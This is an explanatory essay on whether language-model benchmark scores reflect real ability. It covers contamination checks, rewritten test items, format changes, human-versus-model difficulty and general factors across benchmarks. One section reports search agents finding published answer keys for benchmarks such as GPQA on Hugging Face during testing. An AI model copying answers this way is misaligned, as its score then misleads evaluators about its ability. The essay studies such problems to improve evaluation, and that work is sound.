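A model may score well on old questions partly because it saw them in training, so the score alone does not establish that the model would correctly answer new questions of the same kind. To check for this, researchers can search the training data for the questions, compare scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff, write a matching new test, or alter the old one. A search may find copies of a question but doesn't show whether they raised the model's score. A new test can show that a score was inflated, though usually not why.

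### Searching the training data

Companies rarely publish their training data, so usually only the developer can search it. For GPT-4, OpenAI stripped the spaces and symbols from each exam question and picked three random strings of 50 characters. If any string appeared in a training document, OpenAI treated the question as contaminated. It then estimated GPT-4's score from the other questions and reported either that estimate or the score on the full exam, whichever was lower.

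The search flagged 47% of the AP World History exam. A version of GPT-4 that could not see images got a 5, the top mark, on the whole exam but only a 4 on the unflagged questions. This drop is weak evidence that the full score was inflated, because only two of the five written questions were unflagged. GPT-4 earned 80% of the marks on those two and 100% on the other three, and a slightly stricter grader on one essay could account for much of the difference.

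On other exams, removing the flagged questions raised the score. The search flagged 39% of the LSAT, and the text-only score rose from 161 to 167 after the removal. On GRE Quantitative it rose from 157 to 161. Having seen a question should not make it harder, so the flagged questions were probably harder than the rest, or the search had matched something unimportant. The search ignored the answers, and OpenAI acknowledges that this may have produced false matches. Literature exams, for example, reprint passages from novels that also appear on many unrelated websites. The search flagged 92% of AP English Literature, on which GPT-4 scored a 2.

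OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. That seems fair for exact copies, but the method misses reworded ones. Suppose an exam asks about a bus that leaves York with 36 passengers, and a revision website has the same problem about a train that leaves Leeds with 48. The search finds nothing if the rewording changes every stretch of 50 characters. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, written in 2023 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls the method "superficial and sloppy" for this reason. They would prefer a search that compares questions by meaning, but concede that there is no objective rule for how similar is too similar.

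A better search would not remove that difficulty. New questions of the same kind are by definition similar to old ones, and students also prepare with past papers. Claim B depends on whether the model can answer questions that are not in its training data, and a search doesn't test that.

### Before and after the training cutoff

Outsiders can test whether a model saw questions in training if they know when its training data ends. GPT-4's ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He gave it easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and it solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, the chance that the ten problems it solved would all be older ones is 1 in 184,756.

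When Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on easy contest problems from different times in 2021, it regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12. Contest problems do not become much harder in a week, so a difference in difficulty does not explain the gap. Given only the title of a problem, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, although it had no internet access. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that OpenAI used recent contests for its own Codeforces test, so memorization did not inflate GPT-4's very low rating there.

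*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) studied the same effect systematically, using the cutoffs of several GPT models and problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. The models' success rates varied significantly with a problem's release date and with how often it appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. The link with GitHub is useful evidence because a change in difficulty at the cutoff would not by itself explain why models do better on widely copied problems. However, popular problems may also be easier in general.

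Questions published after a model's training may not be new. In 2023, Microsoft researchers tested an early version of GPT-4 on 100 problems that had appeared on the practice site LeetCode after the model was trained, and it did about as well as the site's users. But people often post questions there that they were asked in job interviews, so some of the problems may have circulated for years.

Competitions are a better source because organizers try to set original problems and keep them secret until the event. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held that year. It found signs of contamination in older benchmarks, but also substantial progress on the new problems, which is hard to explain by memorization.

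Programming contests followed the same pattern, somewhat later. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected problems from Codeforces and two international contests, updated the set continuously, and had Olympiad medalists classify each problem. In mid-2025 the best model they tested solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. That September, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and Google DeepMind reported solving ten. These were the companies' own systems, run with unknown amounts of computation, but the problems were new.

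### A new test that matches the old one

Competition problems vary in difficulty from year to year, so a lower score on this year's set may just mean that the problems were harder. To measure how much an old score is inflated, researchers need a new test of the same difficulty.

Suppose that a model gets 90% on an old test and 82% on a new one, with 200 questions in each. The standard error of the gap is

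√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about 1 to 15 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but the real difference could be trivial or very large.

Suppose that people who have seen neither test score 70% on the old one and 66% on the new one. Their four-point drop reflects any difference in difficulty and any additional errors in the new answer key, which lower people's scores too. That leaves about four points of the model's drop unexplained, barely more than the standard error, and chance variation in the people's scores adds further uncertainty. The remaining drop could come from contamination or from something else that affects only the model, such as formulas that did not copy correctly into the prompt or instructions that the testers had tuned on the old test.

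#### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a new test designed to match GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems. Their employer, Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on it. Question writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and, without help from a language model, had to write a new one that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

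The researchers used human participants to check how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could from each set. They solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two older language models also had similar results on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either, so its result is almost no evidence about difficulty.

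The team then tested just over 60 models between April and July 2024.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

The largest drop was eight points, about four times its standard error. Nearly all of Microsoft's small Phi models and the French company Mistral's smaller models did worse on the new problems, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop.

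The size of a model's gap depended on the prompt. With a different set of solved examples and a different answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 to 2.3 points. DeepSeek-Math went from doing three points better on the new problems to doing six points worse. Its GSM8K score rose from 19% to 76%, so the program that extracted the answers had probably missed many of them under the first prompt. The pattern across a family of models is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

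#### Why some models dropped

If a model has memorized a question, it should assign a high probability to the question's exact text. Zhang and colleagues measured this as

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the xᵢ are the successive pieces of text and c is the number of characters. Models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's test questions also tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops and a fairly low probability. One pair of closely related Mistral models had the lowest and the highest probability of all, and nearly equal drops.

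Memorized test questions are probably only part of the explanation. Developers may have trained their models on many problems written in GSM8K's style, or trained several versions of a model and released the one with the best GSM8K score. Both practices can make the published score misleadingly high even when the training data contains none of the test questions, so searching the data for those questions would not reveal the problem.

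The models whose scores dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2 solved half of them, close to the 54% solved by a model with 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated by about six points, so claim B holds for a slightly lower score but not for the exact one.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' steady scores: their developers might have removed the test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models might be good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made no difference. The researchers favored the second because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one of its models.

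### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Writing 1,205 new problems is expensive. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), working mainly at Apple, generated theirs from 100 GSM8K test questions. They turned each question into a template, with blanks for the names and numbers and rules that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number of people. They made 50 versions of each template, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, and other versions by adding an irrelevant clause. They tested 25 models.

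| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as support for the hypothesis that language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The results in each column support this hypothesis to a different degree.

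#### New numbers

The drops from new names and numbers are small for the stronger models and may be partly luck. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 new sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. It scored 88% on the original questions, 5.9 points above its average on the new sets. That is about 1.7 standard deviations, which is high but not extraordinary for a set of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant, but their test treated the score on the original questions as having no sampling error. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that this score is also a sample, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in a revised version of their paper that the drops are not significant if it is treated as one.

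They also point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the average new set. That would be very unlikely if each model's result were an independent coin toss, but all the models answered the same 100 questions. If the original versions happened to have numbers that were easy to work with, nearly every model would do better on them. The new versions did have slightly more three-digit answers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two of the models could add three-digit numbers almost perfectly.

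*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) dealt with this problem by counting logical errors separately from calculation errors. Calculation errors became more common as the numbers grew. When the numbers in GSM8K questions changed slightly, logical errors rose by 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but by only about 1 for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fell by 2 points for two other small models. This roughly agrees with the GSM1k finding that some small models, but not the strongest models, had learned GSM8K too specifically.

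#### More clauses

The harder versions do not test for contamination. A question about the price of a phone call becomes harder for anyone when one added clause changes the rate a second time and another discounts large bills. Accuracy fell faster with the second clause than with the first, which Mirzadeh and colleagues considered important. The faster fall isn't surprising, because errors compound over steps and the discount clause requires both a comparison and a multiplication.

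They also found that training Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one added clause did not improve its performance on questions with two, and suggested that more training data would not improve models' reasoning. But in their table, o1-preview scored about the same with and without the two added clauses. OpenAI had trained it to work through problems at length, so a different kind of training apparently did help.

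#### Irrelevant clauses

The drops in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, a shopper's bill comes to $291, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90.

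Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, in the prompt, but this did not help much. Although some weaker models improved considerably, the stronger ones they highlight did not.

A careful adult would not make these mistakes, but the study did not test people, and children might do worse than one would hope. In a well-known French experiment from around 1980, young pupils were told how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of them added the two numbers. Pupils learn to use every number in a word problem, and a model trained on word problems could easily pick up the same habit.

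Some of the questions are also unclear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the intended answer, but a person might reasonably think the question is about what remains after it.

GSM8K's questions rarely contain irrelevant clauses, so adding one makes a different kind of question. The result is therefore only weak evidence against claim B, which concerns questions of the same kind. It is stronger evidence against claim C, because someone with a general ability to reason about quantities should include small kiwis when counting kiwis, and in 2024 even the best model tested often made such mistakes.

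### Changes of format

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, so a test-taker can sometimes find it without knowing the subject. The simplest way to check for this is to hide the question and show only the options. Aristo, the school-science program, scored 38% this way. In 2024 Nishant Balepur and colleagues ran the same test with four language models on three benchmarks, including ARC and MMLU. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a rule that always picks the most common answer letter, by as much as 33 percentage points.

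Maxime Griot and colleagues made up a gland, the Glianorex, so that nobody could know the answers to questions about it. They had language models write a textbook about the gland and multiple-choice questions on the textbook. Doctors scored 27%, about what guessing would give, while language models that had never seen the textbook averaged 64%. Because language models wrote the questions, the right options may have had a style that other models could detect more easily than in a real exam. But the experiment shows that a model can get a passing score from cues that a specialist doesn't notice.

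Cues like these do not disprove claim B. If next year's examiners write answer options in the same style, a model that exploits the style will do well again. Its score on the old exam would correctly predict its score on the new one, but would be little evidence that the model knows medicine.

In a 2025 experiment, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Every model did worse on the altered questions, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With only 68 questions these figures are imprecise, but most of the drops are too large to be chance. Contamination could explain them, because a model that had memorized the original answers would do worse once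 they were removed. The format could also explain them, because the test-taker has to reject every other option instead of recognizing the right one. Specialists in test design have long warned that this makes questions harder for students too. The study did not measure how doctors would do on the same questions.

A third team, Shrutika Singh and colleagues (2025), tested people as well as models. They rewrote MedQA's multiple-choice questions so that test-takers had to supply the answer. Scores fell by an average of 39 points for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and by 22 points for people.

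Scores inevitably fall somewhat when the four answer options are removed, because test-takers can no longer guess from them. But blind guessing adds at most 25 points to a score. People lost no more than that, but the models did, so they must have used the options for more than blind guessing, perhaps to eliminate bad answers or recognize the right one. Strict grading that rejected correct answers with unexpected wording could also explain part of the loss.

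### Looking up answers during the test

Once someone posts the answer to a test question online, a model with web search can look it up, even if the question was written after the model's training cutoff.

In 2025, researchers at Scale AI examined the search records of AI agents tested on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents had found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The effect on the overall score was small, since even a drop of 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions lowers it by less than half a point. But other sites also have copies, and half a point can decide which model ranks first.

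Doctors and lawyers look things up every day, so a test with web access may resemble their work more closely than one without. But a model may also find the answer to a test question online, whereas nobody will have posted the answer for a new patient. Testers can keep the questions private, block sites that carry them, or check the search records afterwards. Without one of these precautions, readers can't tell how much of the model's score came from research and how much from copying.

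### Leading models since 2025

For today's leading models, most of the evidence on claim B comes from new exams, such as the 2026 entrance exams in Japan, China and Korea, rather than from paired tests like GSM1k. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 74 Korean questions in a row correctly. If its true success rate on such questions is p, the chance of that result is p⁷⁴, which is below 5% when p is under 96%. So if it did not look up any answers, even a perfect score on older papers could overstate its ability on new ones by only about four points.

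That is strong evidence for school-level mathematics and reading, where the leading models no longer showed a drop in 2024. It does not cover small models, including those people can run on their own computers. Small models had the largest drops on GSM1k, so a buyer has more reason to distrust their published scores.

The evidence on irrelevant clauses and unfamiliar formats is older. The newest model in Mirzadeh and colleagues' table is from September 2024, and the newest in the three medical experiments are from early 2025. Scores fell least for models trained to reason at length, on both the kiwi questions and the "none of the other answers" questions. Nearly all leading models are now trained this way, so the drops are probably smaller today, perhaps much smaller. But a single irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points, even though the model scored above 90% on the ordinary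 versions, so high scores on fresh exams do not show that the weakness has gone.

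## What patterns of scores say about general ability

Early programs caught up with people on tests in an unusual order, matching college applicants on SAT analogies more than ten years before any program passed a full fourth-grade science exam. Nearly everyone who can answer graduate-level chemistry questions can also answer those on a middle school test. People tend to assume the same of language models, which is largely why graduate-level scores impress them.

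Claim C is that a model has the general ability that the same score would indicate in a person. A single score can't establish this, but we can get some evidence from which questions the model gets wrong and how its scores on different tests relate to each other.

### Whether models and people find the same questions hard

Test developers often use the Rasch model to describe how ability affects answers. If θ is a person's ability and β is the difficulty of a question, then

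P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

Suppose a chemist gets half of a set of graduate-level questions right, so the chemist's ability θ equals the questions' difficulty. If a middle school question is four units easier, the chemist gets it right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−4)), or 98%. The same calculation works for a language model only if the middle school question is also much easier for the model.

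Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of tasks: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming large cities near a given place, answering science questions, and editing text. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail it. Rearranging "efe" into a word rated 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 rated 35.

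Nearly all the models made more errors as the rated difficulty rose. But they also got some of the easiest questions wrong, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues concluded that users could not count on the newest models to answer correctly at any level of difficulty.

This is less worrying for exams, because the one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, the task closest to a school exam, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Some of the other tasks are hard for reasons specific to language models. Models struggle with anagrams, for example, because they process text in chunks that often span several letters. The easiest questions in a set may also be hard for people. The paper's three example questions about cities all have expected human failure rates above 90%. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use sophisticated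 reasoning techniques, and warn that these may behave differently.

#### Exam questions

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions whose difficulty for students was already known. For the USMLE, more than 300 medical students had tried each question. Li and colleagues treated 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, as a class of students and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the class. Pooling models helps because a single model's errors reflect both the question's difficulty and that model's own weaknesses, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out.

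| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation between difficulty for people and for models | Share of people's hardest third that over 90% of models solved | Share of people's easiest third that under half of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

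A rank correlation of 1 means that the questions have the same order of difficulty for people and models, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The 0.13 for the medical exam is weaker evidence against claim C than it looks, because it partly reflects how few errors the models made. On each of three quarters of the questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, so the rank of most questions depends on at most two wrong answers.

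The last column is better evidence on whether a model that can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones. There were hardly any questions that students found easy but most of the models got wrong, so inferring success on easy questions from success on hard ones seems fairly safe for exams. It is less safe for any particular model, because the column leaves out easy questions that only a minority of models missed.

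How closely people and models agree on which questions are hard depends heavily on the subject. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, estimated the properties of college algebra questions from GPT-3.5's answers, and these estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with those from students. GPT-3.5 is an older model that probably made enough errors to separate easy questions from hard ones, and algebra questions with more steps are likely to be harder for everyone. But *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with test-takers in three subjects and found none reliable enough to replace people in trials of new questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that models can preserve much of the human order of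 difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

Questions that are equally hard for people can differ greatly in difficulty for a language model. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), which used Japanese quiz questions, models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about as well as usual. The human results came from buzzer contests, so the conditions differed, but that seems unlikely to explain why having a Wikipedia entry made a difference only for the models.

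#### Current models

*The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles, grouped by how many of three human judgments were correct. Most models did better when more of the human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles when all three judgments were wrong and 47% when all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three were wrong, and the researchers found no single reason for this when they looked through those puzzles.

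A puzzle that three people fail isn't necessarily exceptionally hard, though. If each person has a 40% chance of solving it, all three will fail 22% of the time (0.6³). The result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol is much better at these puzzles than a typical person, but it provides little evidence about whether the same puzzles are hard for both.

Leading models now make so few errors on school exams that researchers have little to compare with people's errors. Claude's perfect score on 74 Korean exam questions, for instance, doesn't show which of them were hardest for it. Models would make more errors on graduate-level questions, but hardly anyone has measured how large groups of people do on those.

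### How equal scores can hide different abilities

A student and a model may get the same total for different reasons. Psychologists describe this by writing the score on item i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i.

Here ξ is the trait that the test's makers want to measure, such as skill at reasoning about quantities. The intercept α_i is the average score on the item for someone whose ξ is 0. The loading λ_i is how much the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit. The last term, ε_i, covers everything else, such as a lucky guess or a careless slip. (The straight line is a simplification. A question with only right and wrong answers needs a curve like the Rasch model's.)

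Measurement invariance holds if test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores regardless of group. In this equation, the intercepts, the loadings and the distribution of ε_i must be the same for people and models. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

Suppose that a mathematics test has two items worth ten points each, a famous textbook problem and a newly invented one. An average student has a ξ of 0 and a strong student has a ξ of 1. For students, both items have an intercept of 5 and a loading of 2. The model has seen the textbook problem hundreds of times, so for the model that item has an intercept of 9 and a loading of 0. The new problem works the same way for the model as for students. Leaving out ε_i, the scores are:

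| | Textbook problem | New problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong student (ξ = 1) | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Model (ξ = 0) | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Both get 14 points, but the model reasons about quantities only as well as an average student, who would get 10. If the company trained the model until its ξ was 1, its total would rise by two points, whereas the same improvement would raise a student's total by four.

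In this example, the scores on the two items reveal the difference. But if the model had a two-point advantage on every item for some reason unrelated to ξ, its scores would look exactly like a strong student's, and researchers could not tell the two apart from the answers alone. To rule this out, they need evidence from outside the test.

#### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues use this equation to argue that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests, in a paper first published in 2025 and revised in May 2026. They start with how psychologists build a test. Psychologists define a trait, write items that should depend on it, try the items on a sample of the people the test is for, and estimate the loadings. They then drop or rewrite weak items and repeat the process. The loadings that give a score its meaning therefore describe the people the test is for. Sühr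 and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as an amount of the human trait without first estimating loadings for models.

They concede that nobody can prove a model lacks a trait such as personality. But researchers can check whether the equation that fits people's answers also fits the model's.

Their worked example is a personality questionnaire item that asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and estimated a loading of 0.25. When scores have a variance of 1, the squared loading is the share of the variation that the trait explains. Open-mindedness therefore explained 36% of the variation in people's answers but only about 6% in GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers were about as closely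 related to neuroticism, with a loading of 0.24.

The example is weak evidence even about personality. The human answers came from 470 people, while GPT-4's answers varied only because of randomness in one model's output. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, her answers would vary mainly with mood and attention, and the loadings would probably be low too. GPT-4's answers to 18 of the 60 items never varied, so Sühr and colleagues had to exclude those items. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that earlier experiments, which created variation in other ways, found no invariance either.

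#### From personality tests to knowledge exams

People describe themselves on personality questionnaires, and a model that agrees it is inventive may just be giving a common answer. Exam questions test performance, so if a model states the right dose of a drug, its answer is correct however it was produced. A lack of invariance therefore doesn't affect claim A, and claim B can still be true.

Invariance does matter for claim C, which is about the ability behind the answers, and the relevant evidence comes from the exam studies rather than from GPT-4's personality. In the Rasch model, invariance requires each question to be equally difficult for people and for models. The low correlations between human and model difficulty on the USMLE and the SAT suggest that this requirement isn't strictly met, although saturation makes them hard to interpret. The effect of Wikipedia on quiz questions is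 clearer evidence, because it involves a feature that changes the difficulty for only one group.

Strict invariance may be too high a standard, however. Exam boards regularly find questions that favor one group of people over another of equal ability, and they usually drop those questions rather than the whole exam. For claim C, it matters how many questions work differently for models and how much this changes the total score. Measuring this would require item-by-item results from large samples of people and models, and exam boards rarely release such results.

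Sühr and colleagues extend their argument to comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a gain of ten percentage points adds about 176 correct answers in law and about 30 in chemistry. A company could therefore raise its model's overall score considerably by training it on legal material, but it would be absurd to say that this had raised the model's general intelligence.

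### A general factor across benchmarks

The main evidence for claim C is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists found a similar pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain it.

To look for a general factor in models, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They calculate how much of the variation in scores they can reproduce with a single number per model. If they could reproduce all of it, a model's score on one benchmark would be enough to predict its scores on the rest.

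| Study | Models | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) | 29 | 82% by three factors (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) | 591 | 65.6% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) | 77 | Nearly 80% by one component |
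| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 75% by one factor |

Burnell and colleagues are the exception. They found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and "language modeling", which mainly covers tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But the three factors were correlated (0.51 between comprehension and reasoning), as one would expect if something more general contributed to all three. They also had only 29 models for 27 tasks, too few models to establish exactly how many factors there are.

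Ilić and Gignac had far more models, but the structure they had planned to test gave negative values for some variances, which is impossible. A single factor did not fit well. They settled on a general factor for all 12 tests plus a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. The 65.6% comes from this structure, which they chose after looking at the data, and it needed confirmation from other samples.

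Later studies have found evidence of a general factor. In the 2026 analysis, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on that factor. The pattern isn't limited to English. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75% of the variation across eight sets of tasks in Danish.

Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, also uses a single dimension when it combines dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Its formula resembles the Rasch model but adds a number for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. In 2025 Epoch's Greg Burnham found a second dimension in the scores. It separated models that were good at long tasks with tools, but weaker at mathematics and images, from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's models scored so high on it that he called it "Claudiness".

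#### Ability, scale or shared training data

The share of variation that a general factor explains depends on which models the researchers include. Suppose that a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of a general part G and a part specific to that benchmark, and that the three parts are independent. The correlation between the two scores is then

r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(specific)).

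If the sample runs from tiny models to the largest, G might have a standard deviation of 20 points and the specific parts 7 points each. The correlation is then 400/449, or 0.89. If the sample contains only leading models, for which G has a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation falls to 16/65, or 0.25. The specific parts vary just as much in both samples, but the larger differences in G obscure them in the wider one. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15 but hardly at all among ten-year-olds.

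Much of the wide spread in the published samples comes from scale, meaning the models' size and the amount of computation used to train them. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters explained 25% of the variation in the general factor. The 25% figure probably understates the role of scale, since a small model trained on a huge amount of text can beat a larger one trained on less. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the main component rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

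These links with scale fit the warning from Sühr and colleagues about computation, but they don't rule out general ability. More computation could give a model more general ability, just as more schooling could give a person more knowledge. The correlation with scale shows what tends to raise scores, but not what the additional training produces in the model.

Shared training data threatens claim C more directly, because it can raise many scores at once without any broad ability. Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, and can add practice material for all of them. In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt found that newer open models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation on MMLU and GSM8K. Most of that advantage disappeared when they gave all the models the same practice material before testing. Practice doesn't fully explain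 the general factor, since larger models still did better after it, but the result suggests that some of the apparent progress in general ability was preparation for the tests.

The models in these samples are also far from independent. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard on Hugging Face lists about 4,500 models, many of them modified versions of a few originals. Hundreds of variants of one model provide much less information about how abilities correlate than hundreds of unrelated people do.

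A high score on a general factor also means only that a model has more of whatever the benchmarks measure in common than other models do. Concluding that it has the ability a high-scoring person has requires evidence that the tests measure the same thing in models and people.

### When a claim about capability is justified

Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Sühr and colleagues that researchers shouldn't simply give models human tests. But they think the methods psychologists use to justify claims about people can also justify some claims about models. They also see a practical need for such claims. People use one model for more tasks than anyone can test individually, so a trustworthy score for something as broad as legal reasoning would be very useful.

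Someone who claims that a model is good at legal reasoning has to show that its performance holds up on other benchmarks and under other sensible scoring rules. The questions have to cover the essential parts of legal reasoning, which a test without contract law might not do. The claim also needs a theory of what legal reasoning is, how it relates to other abilities and what observable behavior it should produce.

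Researchers would then have to test the theory by checking that scores correlate strongly with other measures of legal reasoning (convergent evidence) and less strongly with measures of other abilities (discriminant evidence). The general factor makes discriminant evidence hard to get. If a new legal benchmark correlates at 0.8 with both existing legal benchmarks and mathematics benchmarks, nobody has shown that it measures anything specifically legal. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that these conditions are demanding, and add that researchers know little about how a language model's processing compares with human thinking.

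#### How benchmark makers support their claims

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only about half of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 27% chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

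A benchmark without such evidence may still measure what its makers intended, but readers often can't tell whether it does, so these counts don't show how many benchmarks are bad. Bean and colleagues give an example that applies directly to human exams. A mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that does well on it may still make errors with larger numbers.

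#### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

An evaluator can make a table of the skills each question requires, instead of interpreting a single total score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe cognitive diagnostic models, a family of statistical models that use such a table. In the strictest of these models, a test-taker who has every skill a question requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Anyone who lacks one or more of those skills answers correctly only with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut.

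Suppose that 80% of the questions on a pharmacy exam require only recall and that 20% also require a dosage calculation. A model has perfect recall but can't do the calculations. With s = 0.05 and g = 0.25, its expected score is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81.

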